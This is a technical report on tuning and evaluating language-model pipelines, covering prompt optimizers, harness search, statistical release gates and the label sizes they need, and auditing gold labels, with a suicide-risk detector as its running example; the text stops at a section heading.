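| Task | Feedback / selection / test examples | Original prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (following precise output instructions) | 150 / 300 / 294 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
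| HoVer (finding the documents to check a claim) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking personal details) | 111 / 111 / 221 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 45 / 45 / 30 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 each | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%, using between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs of the pipeline per task. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9% after 24,000 runs per task, though it scored higher than GEPA on AIME.

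These are single scores without error bars, and the description of the experiments mentions no repeated searches. The batches and the models' outputs vary by chance, so a second GEPA run on the same task could end with a different prompt and a different score. The AIME figure averages five attempts at each question but covers only 30 questions, so the 10-point gain is equivalent to answering three more questions correctly.

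GEPA beat both the original prompt and MIPROv2 on all six tasks with both models, which would be very unlikely if it had no real advantage, so it probably helps in general. The size of the gain on any one task is much less certain, and both models were small ones from 2025.

A search can also return a prompt that performs worse than the original. One variant of GEPA merges candidates that improved different steps of the pipeline. With Qwen3 8B on IFBench, its prompt scored 28.2% on the test set, against 36.9% for the original. GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set, so the merged prompt must have done at least as well as the original on that set. The test set used kinds of instruction missing from the training and selection sets.

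### What the optimizer gets from a label

At a minimum, each label contributes to a candidate's average score. MIPROv2 compares candidates by these averages when it searches combinations, so it can't distinguish two that each get 170 out of 200 conversations right but fail on different ones. GEPA can distinguish them because it also keeps the result for each example.

A label can also come with an explanation. Azarkhalili's notebook on maths problems, *Prompt Optimization for Language Models with DSPy GEPA*, uses a short function to give the language model the correct answer and the full worked solution. The number of correct answers on the test set rose from 47 to 52 out of 90. The comments in DSPy's privacy example provide much less help, since they contain only the two parts of the score and a request to improve both.

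For the risk detector, the "reason" column in the gold set can serve as the explanation, which adds almost no work because the clinicians write it anyway. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using human explanations this way.

How much the explanations add is unclear. Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that showing the optimizer its errors worked no better than showing it random examples, and suspected that the errors alone did not reveal their causes. GEPA supplies more information about the causes, but it also used better models. Explanations can't account for all of GEPA's gain. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, two rival optimizers, TextGrad and Trace, received the same scores and nearly the same written feedback as GEPA, but with GPT-4.1 mini they gained only 6.1 and 3.3 points, compared with GEPA's 12.2.

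Rich feedback can carry details from the labelled examples into the prompt. By default, GEPA instructs the language model to put specific facts about the task into the new prompt, and one of its HotpotQA prompts used the population of Madeira as an example. A prompt tuned on real conversations about suicide could end up quoting one of them, so someone should check the prompt for personal details before release.

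The optimizer also relies on the grader's scores, even when they are wrong. Azarkhalili's grader converts every answer to a whole number, and any answer without digits to zero. On a multiple-choice question, it would accept B when the right answer is C, and the optimizer would count that as a success.

### How to divide the labels

DSPy's documentation says that 30 examples can have substantial value but recommends at least 300. For prompt optimizers, it suggests putting 20% in the training set and 80% in the validation set, which correspond to this report's feedback and selection sets. It notes that this is often the opposite of the split for neural networks but does not explain why.

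The likely reason is that the two kinds of training learn from examples in different ways. Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of weights by small amounts, which takes a lot of data, and the validation set is then needed only to choose between a few versions. A language model that rewrites a prompt can get a usable rule from two or three failures. Telling which of many similar candidates is best is harder and takes a lot of scored examples. GEPA uses most of its runs to score candidates on the selection set.

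The detector team has 300 labels for tuning, 60 of them positive. DSPy's split would put 48 positives in the selection set, and the reverse split would put 12 there. With only 12, one positive caught by chance moves recall by 8 points, so the search would often keep the wrong candidate. The team's own split of 100 and 200 puts 40 positives in the selection set, which is nearly as good as 48. DSPy's lower figure of 30 labels in total would put only about five there, so it is too small for a task like this one.

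Published experiments rarely follow the advice. Agrawal and colleagues put between half and two-thirds of their tuning examples in the selection set. Azarkhalili used 112 examples for feedback and 22 for selection, so each selection example accounted for 4.5 percentage points of the score.

When failures are rare, a small feedback set can lead to many wasted optimization rounds. If the incumbent makes ten mistakes on the team's 100 feedback conversations, about 73% of random batches of three would contain no mistakes. GEPA can't improve on a perfect batch score, so those rounds would produce no new candidate.

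Filling the feedback set with known failures fixes this, as long as the team also adds contrasting cases, such as the user who is moving abroad. Without those cases, a rewrite that flagged every mention of rehoming a pet would look like an improvement until the team tested it on the selection set.

### From prompts to whole harnesses

No prompt can fix some failures. If the detector passes only the last five messages to the model, and a conversation is worrying only when the third and eleventh messages are read together, no instruction will help because the model never sees those two messages together. The team has to change the harness, the code around the model that controls what it sees and does, including its tools, memory and the order of its calls.

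*Meta-Harness* (2026) automates this with a coding agent. According to *HERO* (2026), which compares several optimizers, the agent reads the source code, execution traces and validation scores of earlier candidates, then writes new versions of the harness. It can change the prompts, the memory, the sequence of model calls and how the system checks its own work, while the underlying model stays the same. GEPA's rewriting model, by contrast, receives only one prompt and one small batch at a time.

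In *HERO*, GPT-5 wrote three candidate harnesses per round for 4 to 11 rounds, or 12 to 33 in total. That is fewer candidates than prompt search typically tries, but each can differ much more from the last. The agent could not look up the reference labels. The final choice depended on the candidates' scores, and the original harness stayed in place if no candidate beat it.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that, on a text-classification task, the harness Meta-Harness found was more accurate on average than four baselines and gave the model less text.

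*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea on a larger scale. Nine language models each tried to improve a bare harness with a command line and a way to submit an answer. They could use 160 tasks to find improvements, and the resulting harness was scored on 448 others. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, raising the score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a harness built by people. Most of the gain came from search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5, while on office work it rose only from 38.4 to 41.6.

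The models often found their best ideas early and made harmful changes in later rounds, so a team should keep the version with the best selection score, even if it isn't the last. The team should also expect a smaller gain than 16.6 points, because Huang and colleagues left out tasks on which better harnesses did not tend to score higher, and because a pipeline already in service is usually more developed than a command line and a submit button.

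## The set as statistical evidence: pass conditions and how many labels they need

When a search produces a candidate that scores better than the incumbent, people who see the gold set as statistical evidence use a hypothesis test to decide whether to deploy it. They assume the candidate is below the bar, and deploy it only if its score would be very unlikely under that assumption. Before the test, they write down the chance of a false pass they are willing to accept.

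The main reason to state in advance the chance that a substandard version will pass is that "passed" means little without it. A version of the risk detector with a true recall just under 90% would pass its gate about 63% of the time, which a reader would not guess from "passed" in a release log. Stating the chance in advance also sets the number of labels before anyone has a favourite candidate.

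The risk of a false pass also grows with repeated testing. If a team tests a different substandard version on fresh examples every day, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in 32 days is about 81%.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) develops this view most fully. It presents ease.ml/ci as the first continuous-integration system for machine learning. Continuous integration means running a set of tests automatically on every change to the code. In ease.ml/ci, the user writes a short script that specifies a pass condition, an error tolerance, a reliability level and the number of versions to be tested on the set. The system calculates how many labels this requires, then returns pass or fail for each version a developer submits. In a talk about the system, Renggli and colleagues warned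 that without such guidelines, fast model-building tools give careless users a more powerful "overfitting machine".

### Five forms of pass condition

The simplest pass condition is an absolute bar, such as recall of at least 90%. The release gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) includes bars of 80% for task success and 95% for safety tests. An absolute bar can let the service get worse, because a candidate with 91% recall would pass a 90% bar even if the incumbent had 95%.

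Requiring an improvement over the incumbent prevents that. Users of ease.ml/ci set a small margin for steady progress and a large one, such as 10 points, to keep only major milestones. But a candidate with 70% recall beats an incumbent with 60%, so the detector also needs an absolute minimum.

A limit on changed predictions blocks any new version that disagrees with the current one on more than, say, 10% of examples. It protects users and software that depend on the existing behaviour, which can get worse on some examples even when the average score rises. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 benchmark items 50 times each on three OpenAI models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of its items became reliably worse. The limit blocks good changes as well as bad ones, so many ease.ml/ci users combined it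 with a requirement that the new version improve.

The system's conditions cover only accuracy and changed predictions on the whole set, so a team has to add the other two forms. One is a minimum score for each slice. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that tests grouped by type of risk could reveal regressions that overall metrics missed. But slices are small, so if eight of the 40 positives are in Spanish, a single miss lowers recall on that slice to 87.5%. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, reports an interval but runs no test when a slice has fewer than 25 pairs of examples. That seems a sensible rule for gates too.

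Every extra floor adds another chance of blocking a good version. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates the effect for a pool with 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one, where each test wrongly fails 5% of acceptable models and wrongly passes 30% of unacceptable ones. With 20 independent tests, requiring a model to pass all 20 rejects 64% of the acceptable models. Requiring 15 rejects almost none, and over 99% of the models that pass are acceptable. Requiring only 15 works this well only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes are moderately correlated, even a model that passes all 20 has a 14% chance of being unacceptable. Pollanen also says that requirements that are mandatory in their own right should stay mandatory. A floor on recall for Spanish speakers is arguably one of these, so the team would do better with a few floors it means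 to enforce than with a long list.

The last form is a list of cases that must always pass. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen suite of core tasks and past failures, which runs whenever the model, the prompts or the documents change. In Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, the responsible team adds a test after every production incident. Each case is a requirement the team has chosen, not an estimate of performance, so a version that misses the man who rehomed his dog is unacceptable whatever its recall. However, LLM outputs vary, and a pipeline that gets each of 20 such cases right 98% of the time will fail at least one in a third of test runs. The team should decide beforehand how many times to run each case and how many failures to allow.

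### Hoeffding's bound

For an absolute bar, the number of labels comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a team draws n examples at random and measures accuracy on them. The chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than e is at most exp(−2ne²), whatever the true accuracy is. Setting this equal to d, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/d) / (2e²).

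With a tolerance of one percentage point (e = 0.01) and a failure chance of one in 10,000 (d = 0.0001), the team needs ln(1/d)/(2e²) = 9.21/0.0002, or about 46,000 labels. Halving the tolerance quadruples the count, while making the failure chance ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 labels.

With a bar of 90% and a tolerance of one point, a score above 91% clearly passes and a score below 89% clearly fails. Scores in between are inconclusive, and ease.ml/ci lets the user choose whether to count them as failures, which almost rules out false passes, or as passes, which almost rules out false blocks. Counting them as failures is the right choice for the detector's recall, even though a version with a true recall of 91% would then fail about half the time.

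To measure recall this precisely, the detector team would need 46,000 positives. If 1% of live conversations are positive, a random sample would have to contain 4.6 million conversations.

### The cost of reusing the set

Most teams test many versions on one set. If the developers learn none of the results until the end, the set cannot influence the versions, and the chance that at least one test is wrong is at most the sum of each test's chance of being wrong. To keep that total within d for 32 versions, each test is allowed a failure chance of d/32, which raises the number of labels needed to about 63,000.

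Developers who see each result can adapt the next version to it. Renggli and colleagues assume that the next version depends only on the starting model and the passes and fails so far. Thirty-two results have 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences of passes and fails, and the guarantee must hold for every version that could arise from any of them. Replacing d with d/2^32 adds 32 × ln 2, or 22.2, to the 9.21 in the formula, which raises the number of labels needed to about 157,000.

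| How the team uses the set (d = 0.0001) | Labels at e = 0.01 | Labels at e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 46,000 | 1,800 |
| 32 versions, results withheld | 63,000 | 2,500 |
| 32 versions, each pass or fail disclosed | 157,000 | 6,300 |
| A fresh set for each of 32 versions | 2,028,000 | 81,000 |

The number of labels needed grows logarithmically with the number of versions if results are withheld, and linearly if they are disclosed. The 157,000 figure also assumes that developers see only pass or fail. If they saw the score or the failed examples, many more histories of results would be possible and the guarantee would no longer hold.

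The system counts how often a set has been used and raises an alarm when the count reaches the agreed limit. The user then supplies a new set and can release the old one to the developers. The detector team could reuse its old held-out set as the next selection set.

In a hybrid mode, developers see each result, but the team retires the set after the first pass. While a set is in use, the only possible history is a series of fails, so the count falls back to 63,000. This mode suits a team whose candidates rarely pass. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes another way to limit what developers learn, called the Ladder, which gives feedback only when a version significantly beats the previous best.

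### Labelling only the disagreements

Testing for an improvement takes more labels than testing against an accuracy threshold, because the basic method estimates both accuracies separately, each to within half the tolerance. At e = 0.01 with 32 disclosed results, this method needs about 642,000 labels.

Renggli and colleagues reduce this count for cases where two versions disagree on at most 10% of predictions. The difference between the versions then varies much less from example to example than Hoeffding's bound allows for. Bennett's inequality accounts for this smaller variance and cuts the count to 67,000, or 29,000 with results withheld. The system can check the 10% limit on unlabelled examples.

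The second step is to label only the examples on which the versions disagree, because the others cannot affect the difference between the versions. For a single test, this takes 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label. By the same formula, a guarantee covering 32 disclosed results would take up to about 6,800 labels per version.

The system was tried on eight successive versions of an emotion classifier built for a 2019 competition with 5,509 test items. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labels to test for a gain with a two-point tolerance and 99.8% reliability. With the optimizations, the 5,509 test items were enough.

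Labelling only the disagreements is especially useful for the detector because positives are rare. The team could run both versions on 50,000 live conversations and have clinicians read only those that exactly one version flags. If the versions disagreed on 1% of conversations, the clinicians would read 500. Their labels would show which version catches more at-risk users but not either version's recall, so this comparison could not replace the absolute bar.

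### Paired comparison and McNemar's test

These savings are possible because both versions run on the same examples. Each example scores +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is D, the candidate's accuracy minus the incumbent's. The squared score is 1 for discordant examples, where only one version is right, and 0 for the rest, so its average is q, the share of discordant examples. The variance per example is therefore q − D², and the standard error of the difference over n examples is √((q − D²)/n).

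*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it takes no extra labels. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two designs on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. In the median case, the paired design needed fewer than half as many items as the unpaired one.

In the GEPA step described earlier, the new version caught five positives that the incumbent missed and missed one that the incumbent caught, which raised recall from 80% to 90%. Suppose the held-out set had given the same counts. McNemar's test ignores the 34 positives on which the versions agree, because they provide no evidence about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other six positives would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 5–1, in either direction, would then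 occur 22% of the time (14 of 64 possible outcomes), so a 10-point gain in recall on 40 positives could easily be luck. With six disagreements, only a 6–0 split would reach the usual 5% significance level.

With q = 6/40 = 0.15 and D = 0.10, the variance formula gives 0.14. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, the team needs about 110 positives. This is the variance multiplied by 7.85, which is (1.96 + 0.84)², and divided by D². With a separate sample for each version, the team would need about 196 positives in each.

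Two hundred shared examples can still be too few to reliably detect a difference of several points between two methods. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two methods on 200 questions, of which 18 favoured one and 17 the other. With that much disagreement, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.3 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

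### Intervals for small sets

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages over large samples roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it below a few hundred examples. In their simulations with 100 examples, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when a system gets every example right, because the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data, also did badly.

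They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a simple correction available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval. For 37 catches out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 97%, nearly the same as the exact interval given earlier. Avoiding the CLT matters much more here than which of the better methods is used.

The Bayesian method gives the probability that the true recall is above the required level, which is what the team wants to know. If every recall from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, 37 catches out of 40 leave about a 60% chance that the true recall is above 90%.

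### Repeated runs and related examples

Running the pipeline several times on each example is cheaper than labelling more examples, but it does little to make a single score more precise. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed. Unlimited reruns would therefore have narrowed the interval around a typical model's score by only 14%. Counting the five runs as independent examples made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

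Reruns are much more useful for comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, on a benchmark of 164 programming questions, pairing reduces the smallest significant difference between two models from 11 points to 8. Averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Reruns help less with a single score because much of its uncertainty comes from which problems are in the set, and that uncertainty largely cancels out when both models face the same problems. The detector team should use reruns to choose between candidate and incumbent, and spend its labelling budget on more positives to check the 90% bar.

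Related examples provide less statistical evidence than independent ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual correction is to divide the number of examples by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per source and ρ is the correlation between examples from the same source. This gives the equivalent number of independent examples.

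If the detector's 40 positives came from ten users with four conversations each, and ρ were 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 16 independent conversations. The correlation ranges from about 0.74 for the maths templates to 0.04 for coding tasks from the same repository, so the team should estimate it from earlier results or take one conversation per user.

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that when an LLM judge supplied the labels, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

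### Can a team afford this?

Most teams probably can't label 46,000 items. Renggli and colleagues did find that many of their users considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 versions reasonable, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds each. But a clinician who needs five minutes per conversation would take about 3,800 hours to label 46,000. Anthropic keeps to its figure of 20 to 50 tasks even when the set gates changes to a coding agent's configuration.

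A small set is enough to catch a large regression. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a gate with 60 examples per dataset. When its developers deliberately removed key safety rules from the prompt, the share of outputs that complied with policy fell by more than 90 percentage points.

For smaller differences, the system offers a "cheap mode", which widens the tolerance by a point or two and cuts the labels needed about tenfold for most common conditions. At e = 0.05, the count for 32 disclosed results falls from 157,000 labels to 6,300, and the hybrid mode needs 2,500. A team that accepts a 5% chance of failure and tests one version needs about 600.

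Even 600 is more than the detector needs, because Hoeffding's bound has to hold for any true accuracy, and scores vary less near 90% than near 50%. The exact binomial calculation accounts for this. If the team collects 180 positives and allows at most 11 misses, a version with a true recall of 90% or less will pass no more than 5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 95% will pass about 80% of the time. With only 40 positives, the same limit on false passes would require the pipeline to catch all 40, and a version with 95% recall would fail 87% of the time. The team therefore needs 140 more positives, which at one positive in five means labelling another 700 conversations, or about 58 hours of a clinician's time.

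## Whether the labels are right

The team's 180 positives can support a decision only if they are correctly labeled, and a label can be faulty in three ways. It can be clearly wrong, as when a tired clinician marks a direct statement of intent as negative. It can be disputed because competent clinicians disagree about the conversation, as they do about the exhausted parent's. Or it can be outdated because it follows an earlier standard that conflicts with the current one. The team should correct wrong labels, decide how to count disputed ones, and relabel old entries when the standard changes.

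### Wrong labels in published test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches. They trained a model on each set and picked out the examples where it gave another label a much higher probability than the given one. Five online workers then checked each of these examples, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

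Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. One likely explanation is that the larger models had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. A prompt optimizer could also learn such mistakes. If the clinicians consistently overlook one kind of risk, a prompt that overlooks it too will score higher.

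Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks that many researchers regarded as solved. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. In the 14 text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written and corrected only 26 answers. Most of the faults were therefore in the questions. Some contradicted themselves, such as a maths problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty, while others left out information or had several reasonable answers.

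On most of the benchmarks, these faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but some failures were real. The models, which dated from early 2025, had to say what got full of ink when someone stirred coffee with a pen, and most chose the pen. A team that blames its last few failures on bad labels without checking may be dismissing real errors.

In coding benchmarks, a set of tests serves as the gold label, and tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. Some tests required a particular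 function name that wasn't in the task description. Others checked for features that the description didn't include.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

Labels can also become wrong over time. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of a benchmark for agents that work at a command line, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some instructions didn't match their tests, some tasks had unsuitable resource limits, and others had broken because outside software they relied on had changed. Changes in slang could make the detector's labels outdated in a similar way.

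### The ceiling that wrong labels put on a score

Suppose 5% of a set's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. A perfect pipeline disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 95%. A pipeline that is truly 97% accurate matches the label when both are right (0.97 × 0.95 = 92.15%) and when both are wrong (0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15%), so it scores 92.3% on average. A 95% threshold would block this pipeline even though its true accuracy is above 95%.

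For a true accuracy a and a share e of wrong labels, the expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If 5% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.05), a system with a true accuracy of 95% has an expected score of 90.5%, so a team that wants 95% accuracy could set its passing score at 90.5%. This works only if the errors are random and the team has a good estimate of their rate. Wrong labels also hide part of any improvement, since a true gain of 10 points raises the expected score by only 9.

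The damage to recall is much greater, because negatives outnumber positives. In the held-out set, 5% random errors would turn 2 of the 40 true positives into negatives and 8 of the 160 true negatives into positives. The set would then have 46 labelled positives, of which only 38 were real. A perfect detector would flag only those 38, so its measured recall would be 83% and it would fail the 90% gate.

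A second clinician could reread the 46 conversations labelled positive in about four hours and remove the eight false positives. Finding the two positives mislabelled as negative would mean rereading the other 154 conversations.

### Audits that start from model disagreement

Rereading every question in a benchmark of tens of thousands is impractical, so auditors use models to pick out suspect labels. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) did this for eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They ran ten models and flagged a question if at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same non-gold answer.

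This flagged 1,140 questions. GPT-5.4, with a search tool restricted to authoritative sources, checked 998 of them and confirmed that 238 gold labels (23.8%) were wrong. One of these labels gave the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes. In 653 cases the gold label was right and the models had made the same mistake. In the rest, both answers were wrong or the evidence was inconclusive. Two people reviewed 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46.

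The 23.8% is the share of checked flags that were correct. It isn't an error rate for the benchmarks, because the flagged questions were the ones most likely to have wrong labels. The 238 confirmed errors make up 0.5% of all the questions, which is a minimum, since the audit did not sample the 47,522 questions it left unflagged. The same distinction applies to the other audits:

| Audit | How it picked items to check | Faulty share of checked items | Faulty share of the whole set |
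|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, ImageNet (photographs) | A model gave the label a low probability | 2,916 of 5,440 (54%) | At least 6% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | o3 did not solve the task consistently | 82 of 138 (59%) | At least 16% |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | A filter read the task, its tests and models' attempts | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) of 286 | At least 27% or 34% |
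| Berriche and colleagues | Half the models shared a different answer | 238 of 998 (24%) | At least 0.5% |

An audit that checks only the items where models disagree with the label misses any wrong label that the models match. In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels. This raised the estimated share of problem labels in the whole set from 6% to about 20%. Most of the additional cases were pictures to which two labels applied, and only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures had a clearly better label.

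Models can match a faulty answer key by recalling details missing from the task description, or because the tests are too weak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. In SWE-Bench Pro, some tests accept incomplete fixes. Engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. An audit of only the tasks that models failed would miss these cases.

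For the detector, the biggest danger is a mistake that the pipeline has learned from the clinicians. Suppose ten of the 200 held-out conversations have wrong labels. In six of them, the clinicians marked a wish to be dead as negative, and the pipeline, tuned on labels with the same flaw, doesn't flag it either. The pipeline is right on the other four and makes six unrelated mistakes on correctly labeled conversations. It then disagrees with ten labels and scores 95%, but it is wrong on 12 conversations, so its true accuracy is 94%. A clinician who reviews only the ten disagreements will correct four labels and raise the score to 97%, which is further from the true accuracy.

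An alternative is to assess every item, whether or not models fail it. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) had two language models rate each question against a ten-point checklist. Native speakers then reviewed any question that scored below seven or on which the two ratings differed widely. This process removed 436 of the 14,163 questions in ArabicMMLU, a collection of school exam questions, but only one of 13,986 in a Saudi aptitude test. Some of the discarded questions had no correct option. Others had an empty answer field or an answer number that matched no option, faults that simple code can find. This design can catch wrong labels that the tested models agree with, but it will miss mistakes that the two rating models share.

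The detector team can avoid the problem by having a second clinician relabel all 200 held-out conversations without seeing the first labels or the pipeline's flags, which takes about 17 hours. If that takes too long, the team should at least also relabel a random sample of the conversations where the pipeline and label agree. A small sample offers only modest reassurance, because if nine of 190 such labels were wrong, a sample of 50 would miss all nine about 6% of the time.

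### Measuring disagreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose the second clinician does relabel the whole set, with these results:

| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A: negative | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The clinicians agree on 180 conversations, or 90%. But much of that agreement would occur even if each of them had assigned labels at random, with one in five positive. They would both say positive 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say negative 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

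kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two people who checked the cybersecurity verdicts agreed 94% of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.68, because one verdict was much more common than the others.

Kappa is especially useful when positives are rare. If two clinicians read 1,000 random conversations and each marks ten as positive, but only five are the same, they agree on 99% of the conversations, yet kappa is about 0.5. It may be clearer still to report that 15 conversations were marked positive by at least one clinician and five by both.

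Low agreement may mean that the clinicians were careless, that the guide was vague, or that the conversations are open to two readings. To tell which, a reader needs to know how the labelling was done, and published work often leaves that out. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how computational linguistics papers describe their human evaluations of longer generated texts. They read 284 papers in full and used a language model to analyse more than 1,800 others. Only about half of the papers included the guidelines given to annotators or justified the qualities they asked annotators to rate. Hardly any calculated in advance how many examples they needed.

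These findings cover what papers report, and some researchers may have written good guidelines without publishing them. The counting was lenient, though, because a paper received credit for giving any information on a point.

Even after three weeks of training, Mei and colleagues' annotators agreed with the lead researchers on only 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Most of those questions asked only whether a paper reported some fact. Judging a stranger's state of mind from a chat is harder, even for a clinician, so a kappa of 0.69 would not be a sign of incompetence.

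### One answer or a spread of answers

Teams usually resolve disagreement by adjudication, in which a lead expert or a majority vote decides on one label. A single label suits a written standard, because people who consult it need to know what the team decided. It also gives an optimizer a consistent target. But a disputed label then counts as much toward the score as an obvious one.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the spread of raters' opinions when more than one answer is reasonable. It separates three causes of variation in human ratings: real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to choose one option when two seem reasonable. To remove the third, the paper proposes asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable (a "response set").

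Ten clinicians might all consider either label defensible for the exhausted parent's conversation. If each has to choose one, eight might pick negative out of habit. The majority label is then negative, and a pipeline that flags the conversation is marked wrong, even though all ten clinicians consider a flag defensible. If they instead give response sets, which list every label they consider defensible, all ten include positive.

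The team still needs a rule for turning these answers into a decision, such as treating a conversation as positive if at least half of the clinicians include that label. Guerdan and colleagues describe this cutoff as a policy choice. The team might show a banner of helplines if a quarter of clinicians consider "positive" reasonable, but require three-quarters before sending a message to the user's friend. It couldn't apply both rules if it had only a single adjudicated label for each conversation.

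The choice between the two kinds of rating also affects which LLM judge is selected. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. People and models tend to resolve ambiguous items differently, so a judge can seem wrong when it has picked a different but reasonable answer.

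Estimating how raters' labels divide on each conversation is expensive because it takes many raters. Even with ten, the share who choose positive has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and most teams have only two or three clinicians. These teams can still get much of the benefit by adding a third option, "either label is defensible", and scoring the conversations that receive it separately.

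Suppose 6 of the 40 held-out positives are disputed, and 2 of the pipeline's 3 misses are among them. Recall is then 33 out of 34 on the clear positives and 4 out of 6 on the disputed ones. The pipeline is very good at clear cases and weaker on those where the clinicians also hesitate, a difference that isn't visible in the overall recall of 92.5%.

Deleting the disputed conversations would make the detector's job look easier than it is, because it will still have to classify ambiguous conversations from real users. Vendrow and colleagues did remove ambiguous questions, but they did so to be certain that every remaining failure was the model's fault.

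### Standards that change during labelling

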